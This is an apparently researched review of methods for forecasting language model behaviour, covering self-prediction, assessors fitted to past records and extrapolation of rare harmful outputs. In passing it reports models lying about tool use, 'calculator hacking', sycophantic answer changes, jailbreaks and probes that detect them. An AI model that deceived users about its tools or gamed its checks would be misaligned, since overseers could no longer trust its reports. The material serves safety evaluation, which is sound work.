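The training also slightly changes the target's behaviour. Binder and colleagues scored each forecast against the trained model's answers rather than the original's. A developer who wants to forecast the original model can't assume that the two behave alike, particularly since Blandfort and Pawar found in 2026 that training on a model's own behavioural record also changes the behaviour it is meant to predict.

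### Predicting probabilities

The training examples contained only the model's answer at temperature 0, so they gave no direct information about how often it would give other answers at a higher temperature. Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models could predict those frequencies anyway.

Suppose a model is asked to name an animal and answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of both "cat" and "bat" is "a". If the model were perfectly calibrated and were asked many times to predict the second character of its answer, it would predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A model that had learned only its most common answer would predict "a" every time.

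For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 20 direct answers and 20 forecasts at temperature 1. They grouped the properties by their frequency in the direct answers and measured the average gap between those frequencies and the forecasts. For second characters in the animal lists, training Llama to predict itself cut the gap from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

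Llama also showed an advantage on the first word of its answers, but not on its choices in dilemmas or on multiple-choice options. The good calibration is therefore clearest for spelling and wording, which matter little for forecasting misconduct. It also comes from counting repeated forecasts about a single prompt. Untrained models do poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests at the different task of stating their behaviour rate over a whole class of situations.

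### Forecasts after the model has changed

A forecaster that relies on old records will be wrong when the model's behaviour changes. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it again on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions. This also changed GPT-4o's answers to some prompts outside the examples, and the test used those prompts.

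GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The forecasts had therefore changed with the behaviour, although nobody had trained the model on the correct new forecasts. The gap was largest for dilemmas (76.0% against 24.0%) and smaller for the third character (24.9% against 18.3%). GPT-4's results were similar, but GPT-3.5's were weaker.

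If this held more generally, developers could update a model without collecting new records to train its forecasts. But on average about 43% of GPT-4o's forecasts matched neither its old nor its new behaviour. The models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change the behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the published experiment did not include any.

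### Internal self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose an explanation that they call self-simulation, in which the model computes its answer internally and then works out the property from it. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed series of layers, and one trip through all of them is a forward pass. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", with a question about the second character of the response. The computation would have two steps:

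1. The earlier layers compute the word that the model would have produced, such as "Fuji".
2. The later layers take that word and compute its second character, "u", which is the only thing the model writes.

Self-simulation would explain why a model predicts itself better than an outsider does. The model would simulate its answer with the same weights that produce the real one, so the simulation would reflect its individual habits without needing a record of them. Self-simulation would also explain why a model's forecasts change when its behaviour does, since fine-tuning that changes the real answer would change the simulated one too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that nobody could recover the simulated response from the prompt alone.

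Self-simulation should fail on long responses. A model writes a story one token at a time, and each token takes a forward pass that depends on the tokens before it. If the main character's name first appears as the thirtieth token, the model normally produces it after 29 earlier passes. To forecast the name without written reasoning, the model has to produce it almost immediately, with none of the story to work from. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't fit 29 passes into one.

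Accuracy falls quickly for later words. Binder and colleagues found that, after training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response with 61.6% accuracy, the second with 15.1% and the third with 8.6%. Llama's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 12.2% and then 6.1%. One would expect this drop if the models were simulating themselves, since the second word depends on a first word that the model hasn't written.

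However, the length of the simulation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy also fell from 58.4% for the first character to 38.7% for the third, and those characters usually belong to the same word. Models process text in tokens rather than letters, so some of the errors probably come from the second step, in which the model spells the word it has computed. Binder and colleagues did not look inside a model to see whether either step takes place, and they describe the mechanism as speculation.

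### Long responses and sycophancy

In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues had asked models to predict properties that depend on more of the response. Most models did no better than always giving the most common answer. They could not predict the main character's name in a 500-word story, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive or negative. One review prompt named an obscure Peruvian drama and told the model to express strong approval or disapproval. Nothing in the prompt favoured either verdict, so the model had to predict a choice it would normally make while writing.

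Training on short answers did not produce a general ability either. GPT-4o's score on a closely related task, predicting its own tokens, rose from 0.26 to 0.41. But its overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. A version of GPT-4o trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

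The result was different for sycophancy. After training on a record of its own behaviour, Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if the user replied "Are you sure?", against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same record, reached 76.5%. The behaviour was fairly predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it. A developer could get an equally good forecast from another model without fine-tuning the target.

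More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved on unseen cases, including cases from a source not in the training data. But Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did when trained on the same data, and vice versa.

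### Running the model instead

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the model. Running it takes one short response and gives the actual answer, whereas the trained GPT-4o's predictions were wrong about half the time. Self-prediction would be most valuable for long tasks that are expensive or dangerous to run, but in these experiments it worked only for responses of a few words.

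A model can also run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided under different circumstances. It proposes letting the model send a controlled prompt to its own API, the interface through which software calls the model, and read the response. Although the title calls this "self-simulation", the copy actually runs and produces a written output, so the method avoids the limits of internal self-simulation. However, it again requires the compute to run the model and a realistic situation to put it in.

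### Introspect-Bench

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without any self-prediction training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. As in the 2024 experiments, the models must make their predictions without writing out their reasoning.

- **Later words.** The model predicts the *k*-th word of its response to an open-ended request, such as a piece of creative writing.
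- **The outcome of later reasoning.** The model reads an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and predicts how likely it would be to choose each one after reasoning step by step.
- **The source of a response.** The model reads one of its own responses and identifies which of several similar prompts produced it.
- **Clues.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

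The first two tasks are forecasts. The other two involve inferring what produced a given output, so they are less relevant to predicting behaviour. The table gives scores for seven of the models.

| Model | *k*-th word | Outcome of reasoning | Source prompt | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% | 42.2% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% |
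| Qwen3 235B | 56.4% | 65.1% | 42.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 97.6% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

No model is best at every task, and the clue task is too easy to show differences between them. The scores for predicting the *k*-th word look surprisingly high. Untrained GPT-4o scored 55.8%, whereas even after training it had predicted only 15.1% of second words in the 2024 tests. The prompts may explain much of the difference, since many stories open with stock phrases such as "Once upon a time". Naphade and colleagues don't report how well always guessing the most common word would score, which would show how much stock openings matter. They also give the range of *k* as 1 to 10 in the main text but 1 to 3 in the appendix, and predicting a tenth word would be much harder than predicting a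 third.

The researchers also asked the models to predict each other. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This was an easier test than the one in 2024, because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. It shows that a model can predict itself better than an outsider who has no records of its behaviour, but a developer would normally have those records.

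### Predicting the outcome of reasoning

The dilemma task comes closest to the long responses that defeated the 2024 models. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas by combining types of moral conflict, relationship, setting and complication. They kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most clearly. For each dilemma, they compared three estimates of how likely the model was to choose each action:

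- *p*, the average of ten answers that the model gave after reasoning step by step
- *p′*, its forecast of that result, made without reasoning
- *p\**, its immediate answer to the dilemma, also without reasoning

The immediate answer is a useful control. If a model's first reaction usually agrees with its considered decision, it can forecast the decision well just by reporting its first reaction. To count as predicting its later reasoning, the model has to produce a forecast closer to *p* than *p\** is. The researchers measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

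KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(action) × log[*p*(action) / *q*(action)]

If a model chooses action A 90% of the time after reasoning, a forecast of 80% has a divergence of about 0.04, while an immediate answer of 50% has a divergence of about 0.37.

In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2, the forecasts were much closer to the reasoned decisions than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason. The result suggests that a forecast can add something to a first reaction. However, asking what a future self will conclude may simply produce more cautious probabilities, which could lower the divergence because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-5.2 what a capable AI agent in general would decide.

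Independent evidence suggests that some decisions take shape before the written reasoning does. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe was highly accurate before the response began, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction linked to the decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. A model that has partly settled on an action could predict it without simulating all the reasoning in between. This would not help with decisions that depend on something the model has not yet seen, such as the contents of a file.

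### Attention diffusion

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They compared its internal computation when it answered a dilemma immediately with its computation when it forecast what it would decide after reasoning. In the example they show, the two predictions diverge at layer 60. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and at that layer the model spread its attention more evenly when forecasting. They call this attention diffusion and suggest that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning.

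Replacing the attention pattern of the immediate answer with that of the forecast accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two predictions. So attention diffusion seems to have some causal effect, but most of the difference comes from something else. Attention was more diffuse during the forecast across all the dilemmas. But the forecasting prompt is also longer, and attention can spread over the extra tokens. A control prompt of equal length that didn't ask for a forecast would help separate the effect of forecasting from the effect of length.

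Another of their experiments suggests how a model could learn to predict itself without training on hypothetical questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be. Training on behaviour alone had also changed GPT-4o's forecasts in 2024. Qwen3-8B may simply have learned to associate each prompt with a word, which it then gave both when responding to the prompt and when asked about its response.

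## Fitting a statistical model to recorded behaviour

An assessor learns from records of the target model's past behaviour. Given the features of a new task, it returns the probability that the target will succeed or show a given behaviour. It does this without running the target, whereas self-prediction requires the target to answer a question for every forecast.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) points out that an assessor can predict any score, including one for toxicity or safety. An assessor for a self-driving car could predict whether the car will complete a planned journey safely. An outside auditor could build an assessor from test results, because it is separate from the system it assesses. Most work on language models, however, predicts whether an answer will be correct, probably because correctness can be scored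 against a benchmark's answer key and there is no such key for conduct.

### The logistic form

The simplest assessor uses a single feature, such as the task's difficulty *d*. Suppose that the records of some target lead to this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 0.8*d*)))

For an easy task with *d* = 1, the inner bracket is 1.2 and the probability of success is 77%. For a hard task with *d* = 4, it is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. Success and failure are equally likely at *d* = 2.5.

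The numbers 2 and 0.8 come from the records, which list the difficulty of each past task and whether the target succeeded. A fitting program searches for the two numbers that make those outcomes most probable. The 0.8 describes how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, and the 2.5 can measure the target's ability. Psychologists use the same formula to analyse exams, in a field called item response theory. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from how other people did on it, which doesn't work for a question nobody has tried. An assessor for new tasks needs features that someone can work out from the task alone.

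Researchers mostly score assessors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task that the target got right than to a randomly chosen task that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. An assessor can order tasks well while overstating every probability, so researchers also report calibration error. To calculate it, they group the forecasts by predicted probability, compare each group's average forecast with its share of successes, and average the gaps.

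### Rated task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single measure of difficulty with 18 ratings. Each rating measures how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding of other people's beliefs. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A question about someone who doesn't know her marble has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer by luck, which separates open questions from multiple-choice ones.

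Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and their targets were 15 language models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each target, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first split the questions by whether their reasoning demand is above 3 and then by whether they are multiple choice. Unlike the logistic formula, a random forest can represent a target that fails whenever any one demand exceeds its ability.

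They compared this assessor with two others that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that received word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words' meanings. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC across the targets, with more weight on the more accurate targets, and the calibration error in brackets.

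| Questions in the test | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ordered questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did. Training on the ratings took 4 seconds per target on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama, though producing the ratings also takes computing time. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Embeddings carry the subject and wording of a question, so the forest may have learned mainly which benchmarks were hard, which doesn't help with a benchmark it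 has never seen.

The ratings also lost accuracy, especially for reasoning models. AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data. Many benchmarks have combinations of demands that the others lack, and few questions were hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect broader data to restore most of the lost accuracy, but they haven't tested this. The shortage of hard questions will be worse for newer models, which can answer many of the questions that o1 got wrong.

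The figures are from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* has since published the study, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe* page, which is named after the set of rated questions.

### Forecasting a new model from a few results

An assessor built for one target doesn't apply to the next, and running a new model on 16,108 questions takes time and money. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, had earlier proposed a way to reuse other models' records:

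1. From questions that many models have already answered, choose a small reference set.
2. Describe each model by the list of reference questions it got right and wrong.
3. Train one assessor on all the models together. Its input is that list plus the features of a further question, and its output is the probability that this model answers the further question correctly.
4. Run the new model on the reference set only, and let the assessor predict the rest.

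The reference answers indicate what kind of model the new one is. If it fails the reference questions on arithmetic and passes those on law, the assessor can base its forecasts on earlier models with the same pattern. The method can also forecast answers to questions that no model has yet attempted, which the cross-model mean can't do.

The team tested this on the published results of 30 models on the HELM-Lite benchmark, and on OpenAI models up to an early-2024 version of GPT-4, using 22 reasoning datasets. When the new questions resembled the training questions, the shared assessor did about as well as assessors that had full records of each model. Choosing reference questions at random worked as well as more elaborate selection methods. On unfamiliar kinds of question, every assessor did much worse and no method was consistently best.

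Pacchiardi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict. The later results with rated demands suggest that the assessors' input features were partly responsible. Those features represented each question's text, mostly as embeddings. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, text embeddings also failed on new benchmarks, while demand ratings for the same questions kept much of their predictive value. Neither study tested a shared assessor that used both demand ratings and a new model's reference results.

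Borrowing records also assumes that the new model's strengths and weaknesses go together as they did in earlier models. A new training method could break that pattern. For instance, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step were much better than other models at reasoning but not at recalling knowledge, so an assessor trained only on older models might make wrong predictions from a reasoning model's reference results.

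### Why the predictor and its target belong together

An assessor can score highly even when its target is unreliable, because a model that fails every task is perfectly predictable. The benchmark in *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks pairs, each made up of a language model and an assessor for it.

Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its assessor gives every question a 70% chance of success. Model B answers only 50 correctly, but its assessor gives those 50 a 95% chance and the others 5%. A user who can tolerate errors in at most 10% of answers can't use model A, because its assessor rates the right and wrong answers the same. The same user can rely on model B for half the questions and send the rest elsewhere, which makes model B more useful despite its lower accuracy.

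PredictaBoard measures this with an accuracy-rejection curve. It rejects the questions that the assessor thinks the target is least likely to answer correctly, then plots the target's accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. The main score is the largest share of questions a user can keep while holding the error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. The score rises with a better assessor or with a target whose failures follow a clearer pattern.

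An assessor's Brier score can also mislead when considered alone, because it depends partly on how often the target succeeds. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. An assessor that always forecasts 10% scores 0.09 on a target that succeeds 10% of the time, while one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on a target that succeeds 50% of the time. The first score looks almost three times as good, although neither assessor distinguishes between questions.

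The benchmark includes the individual answers of 41 models to 11,383 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which researchers can use to train and test assessors. For 38 of the models, it adds 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard to test assessors on unfamiliar material. An assessor may read the target model's internal activations but not its answer. This rule ensures that the assessor is forecasting, and it avoids generating answers that the assessor could have rejected in advance.

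The same reasoning would apply to misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its responses, always after the same recognisable kind of request, could be safer to deploy than one that misbehaves in 0.5% at random, because the developer can block or supervise that kind of request. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to safety, but the 2025 version covers only whether answers are correct.

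### Putting questions to the target

Two other methods ask the target model questions and use its answers as features in a fitted statistical model. This requires running the target, so these methods lose the main convenience of an assessor.

The first comes from Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*. The target answers a question and then receives several follow-up questions about its confidence in that answer. As the preprint, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), explains, the features are the probabilities that the target assigns to replying "yes":

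*z*ⱼ = P("yes" | question, answer, follow-up *j*)

A linear model then multiplies each *z*ⱼ by a fitted weight and adds the results to predict whether the answer is correct. The weights correct for the target's response patterns. If the target's responses express confidence in nearly everything, the follow-up question about confidence gets a weight near zero and others count for more. The forecaster needs the target's token probabilities, which not every provider discloses, but not its internals.

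Sam and colleagues report that the method reliably predicted correctness on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and could outperform linear models that read the target's internal activations. In a test closer to behaviour, it distinguished a normal model from one instructed by its system prompt to answer wrongly or put bugs in code. This helps detect a tampered model, but it doesn't forecast how often an ordinary one will misbehave. Because the follow-ups come after the answer, the method can check an existing response but can't predict one. It is therefore suited to cases where an existing answer is hard to grade.

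A statistical model fitted to recorded behaviour predicts a language model's choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models how likely something was, for example that a patient had kidney disease, and used a fitted formula to turn the reply into a forecast of whether the model would recommend screening. This differs from self-prediction because the question is about the world, not about what the model would do.

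The formula assumes that the model acts as if it had a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For decisions where the prompt sets a threshold *t* ("screen if the probability is at least 20%"), one version is:

log-odds of acting = α + β × [log-odds(*z*) − log-odds(*t*)]

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With α = 0, β = 2 and a threshold of 20%, a model whose belief is 30% acts 75% of the time, and one whose belief is 10% acts 16% of the time. A larger β makes the switch at the threshold sharper.

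Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to guess. Each case came with 16 prompts, of which three asked for a probability in different forms and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decision prompts set a threshold, some stated the penalty for each kind of error, and some offered a bet. For instance, a bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%.

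For the most capable models, the fitted belief predicted replies on unseen cases with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to replies with more than two possible values. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, AUROC for the best models was close to 1, even when they also left out one way of framing the decision. Weaker models were harder to predict, and forecasts for them lost more accuracy in unfamiliar settings. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

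This is far better transfer than any correctness assessor has achieved, but the task is easier. The model has already read the case and stated or revealed its belief about it, so only the last step, from belief to decision, has to be predicted. In most of the prompts, the user also spells out the rule the model should follow. Asking for the probability takes about as much compute as asking for the decision, so the method saves compute only when one reply predicts many decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power (measured above chance) of all the other replies combined.

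A further experiment shows that a belief measured in one conversation applies only partly to another. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. Decisions were generally easier to predict from replies that followed the same reasoning than from replies that followed different reasoning. A forecast made before a model's release can use only replies that followed different reasoning from that behind the decisions it predicts.

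A third source of features is the target's internal activations. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes probes that use a model's representation of the prompt to predict properties of the whole response before the model generates a token. A warning system built on these probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) by 91%. The probes also worked on datasets they weren't trained on. This is one of the few results here about conduct. The method requires at least the computation needed to read the prompt. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor usually can't use it.

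### From correct answers to conduct

To predict conduct, an assessor needs labelled examples of the target's behaviour in different situations, and features that distinguish the situations in which the behaviour of interest occurs. Demand ratings may not be enough, because they describe how hard a task is, and a model can give a dishonest answer even when it is fully capable of an honest one.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings for propensities, the tendencies that lead a model to act in one way rather than another. Greater ability should always help on a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless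 one gambles on the $500, so a model needs moderate risk aversion to choose well.

The logistic curve only rises or falls, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two of them to make a hill:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The factor *A* makes the peak equal to 1, and the slope *a* increases for narrow ranges to keep the probability near 50% at each limit. In the gambling example, the limits are −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 chooses correctly every time, a model at 1 does so 54% of the time, and a model at 2 does so 17% of the time. If a propensity can never be too high for the task, the upper limit disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic one.

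Adding propensity ratings to the 18 demand ratings slightly improved the assessor's forecasts of whether a model would answer correctly. Across 12 models and six existing benchmarks, AUROC rose by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training (p = 0.0068). On benchmarks included in training, it rose by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The experiment supports using propensities to forecast correct answers, but leaves open whether task ratings can forecast misconduct.

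*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics and 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote each item to suit a particular range of propensity levels, and GPT-5.1 then rated the items without seeing the intended ranges. GPT-5.1's range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Since many items differ from their intended range by a level on a seven-level scale, estimates based on them could be imprecise. Romero and colleagues did not use the items to measure any model.

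Conduct is harder to predict than correctness because the behaviours of interest are rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 200 of every 100,000 responses, about the rate at which GPT-5.4 lied about tools. An assessor that flags 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have a high AUROC. But it would raise 4,990 false alarms for 180 correct ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be right. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review but not for blocking them.

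To forecast the overall rate of a behaviour, the forecaster can average the assessor's probabilities over a realistic sample of situations, without identifying individual cases. Errors on single cases partly cancel. Calibration then matters more than ranking cases correctly, because an average forecast one percentage point too high would put a true rate of 200 per 100,000 at 1,200 per 100,000. No study described here tests an assessor on rates that low. Blandfort and Pawar score outside predictors on conduct, but they use the cross-model mean and a language model acting as an analyst rather than a fitted assessor.

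Records also go out of date when an update or a new system prompt changes the target's behaviour, and an assessor then needs new ones. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, however, GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly adjusted when its behaviour changed.

New kinds of misbehaviour are the hardest for a statistical model to predict. An assessor trained on the records of models before GPT-5.1 could not have learned to predict calculator hacking, whatever features it used, whereas deployment simulation runs the new model itself. If a behaviour is known but too rare to show up in a test, a forecaster can still fit a curve to the most extreme results and extrapolate.

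## Extrapolating from tests to rare behaviour

A developer who simulates 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In a deployment of 1 billion conversations, the same failure would occur about 100 times. Williams and colleagues use a failure this rare to illustrate the limits of deployment simulation. Even if the simulation finds no such failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

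To predict such failures without a much larger sample, a forecaster can either measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate, or test risky situations more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the imbalance.

### Elicitation probabilities

If a test finds no failures, a forecaster cannot extrapolate from the failure count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled response to that query shows the behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer in 3 of 1,000 responses to the same query, the estimate is 0.003.

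Testing a single response per request can miss much of the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

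### From ten scores to a power law

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so any forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and estimate how rare each one is. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for roughly the 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest for the 1-in-100 query. If *S*(ψ) is the share of all queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line:

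log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above *x* is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(*x* − μ)/β), μ is the location and β is the spread. When *x* is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of the share is about −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line in *x*.

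The theory does not establish that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they are by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss changes predictably with the logarithm of the computation used. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the line plausible, but whether it holds has to be checked by measurement.

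The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ* + *b*.
2. Solving for *Q* gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
3. Converting the score back to a probability gives −log *p* = exp(−*Q*) = exp(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*).

The last line is a power law. Since *a* is negative, −log *p* shrinks as *n* grows, so *p* rises towards 1.

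Jones and colleagues print the second step with −*b* instead of +*b*. This must be an error, since it contradicts the previous line of their derivation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the formula with the correct sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.01. Then −log *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Under the power law, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

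| Query | −log *p* | *p* | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | forecast |

The line here has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −15.58. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.99 instead of 0.13.

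### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries of a deployment. In the example, it is about 0.13 for 100,000 queries. This risk matters most when an attacker who finds a successful query can send it repeatedly.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, one finds the *n* at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 1 query in 47 million. Behaviour frequency differs from behaviour rate. For example, a query that produces the behaviour 40% of the time adds to the rate but not to the frequency at a threshold of 0.5.

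Aggregate risk is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each of the *n* queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure for a failure that would be catastrophic even once.

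### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

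The method was compared with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of 10.

| | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
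| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

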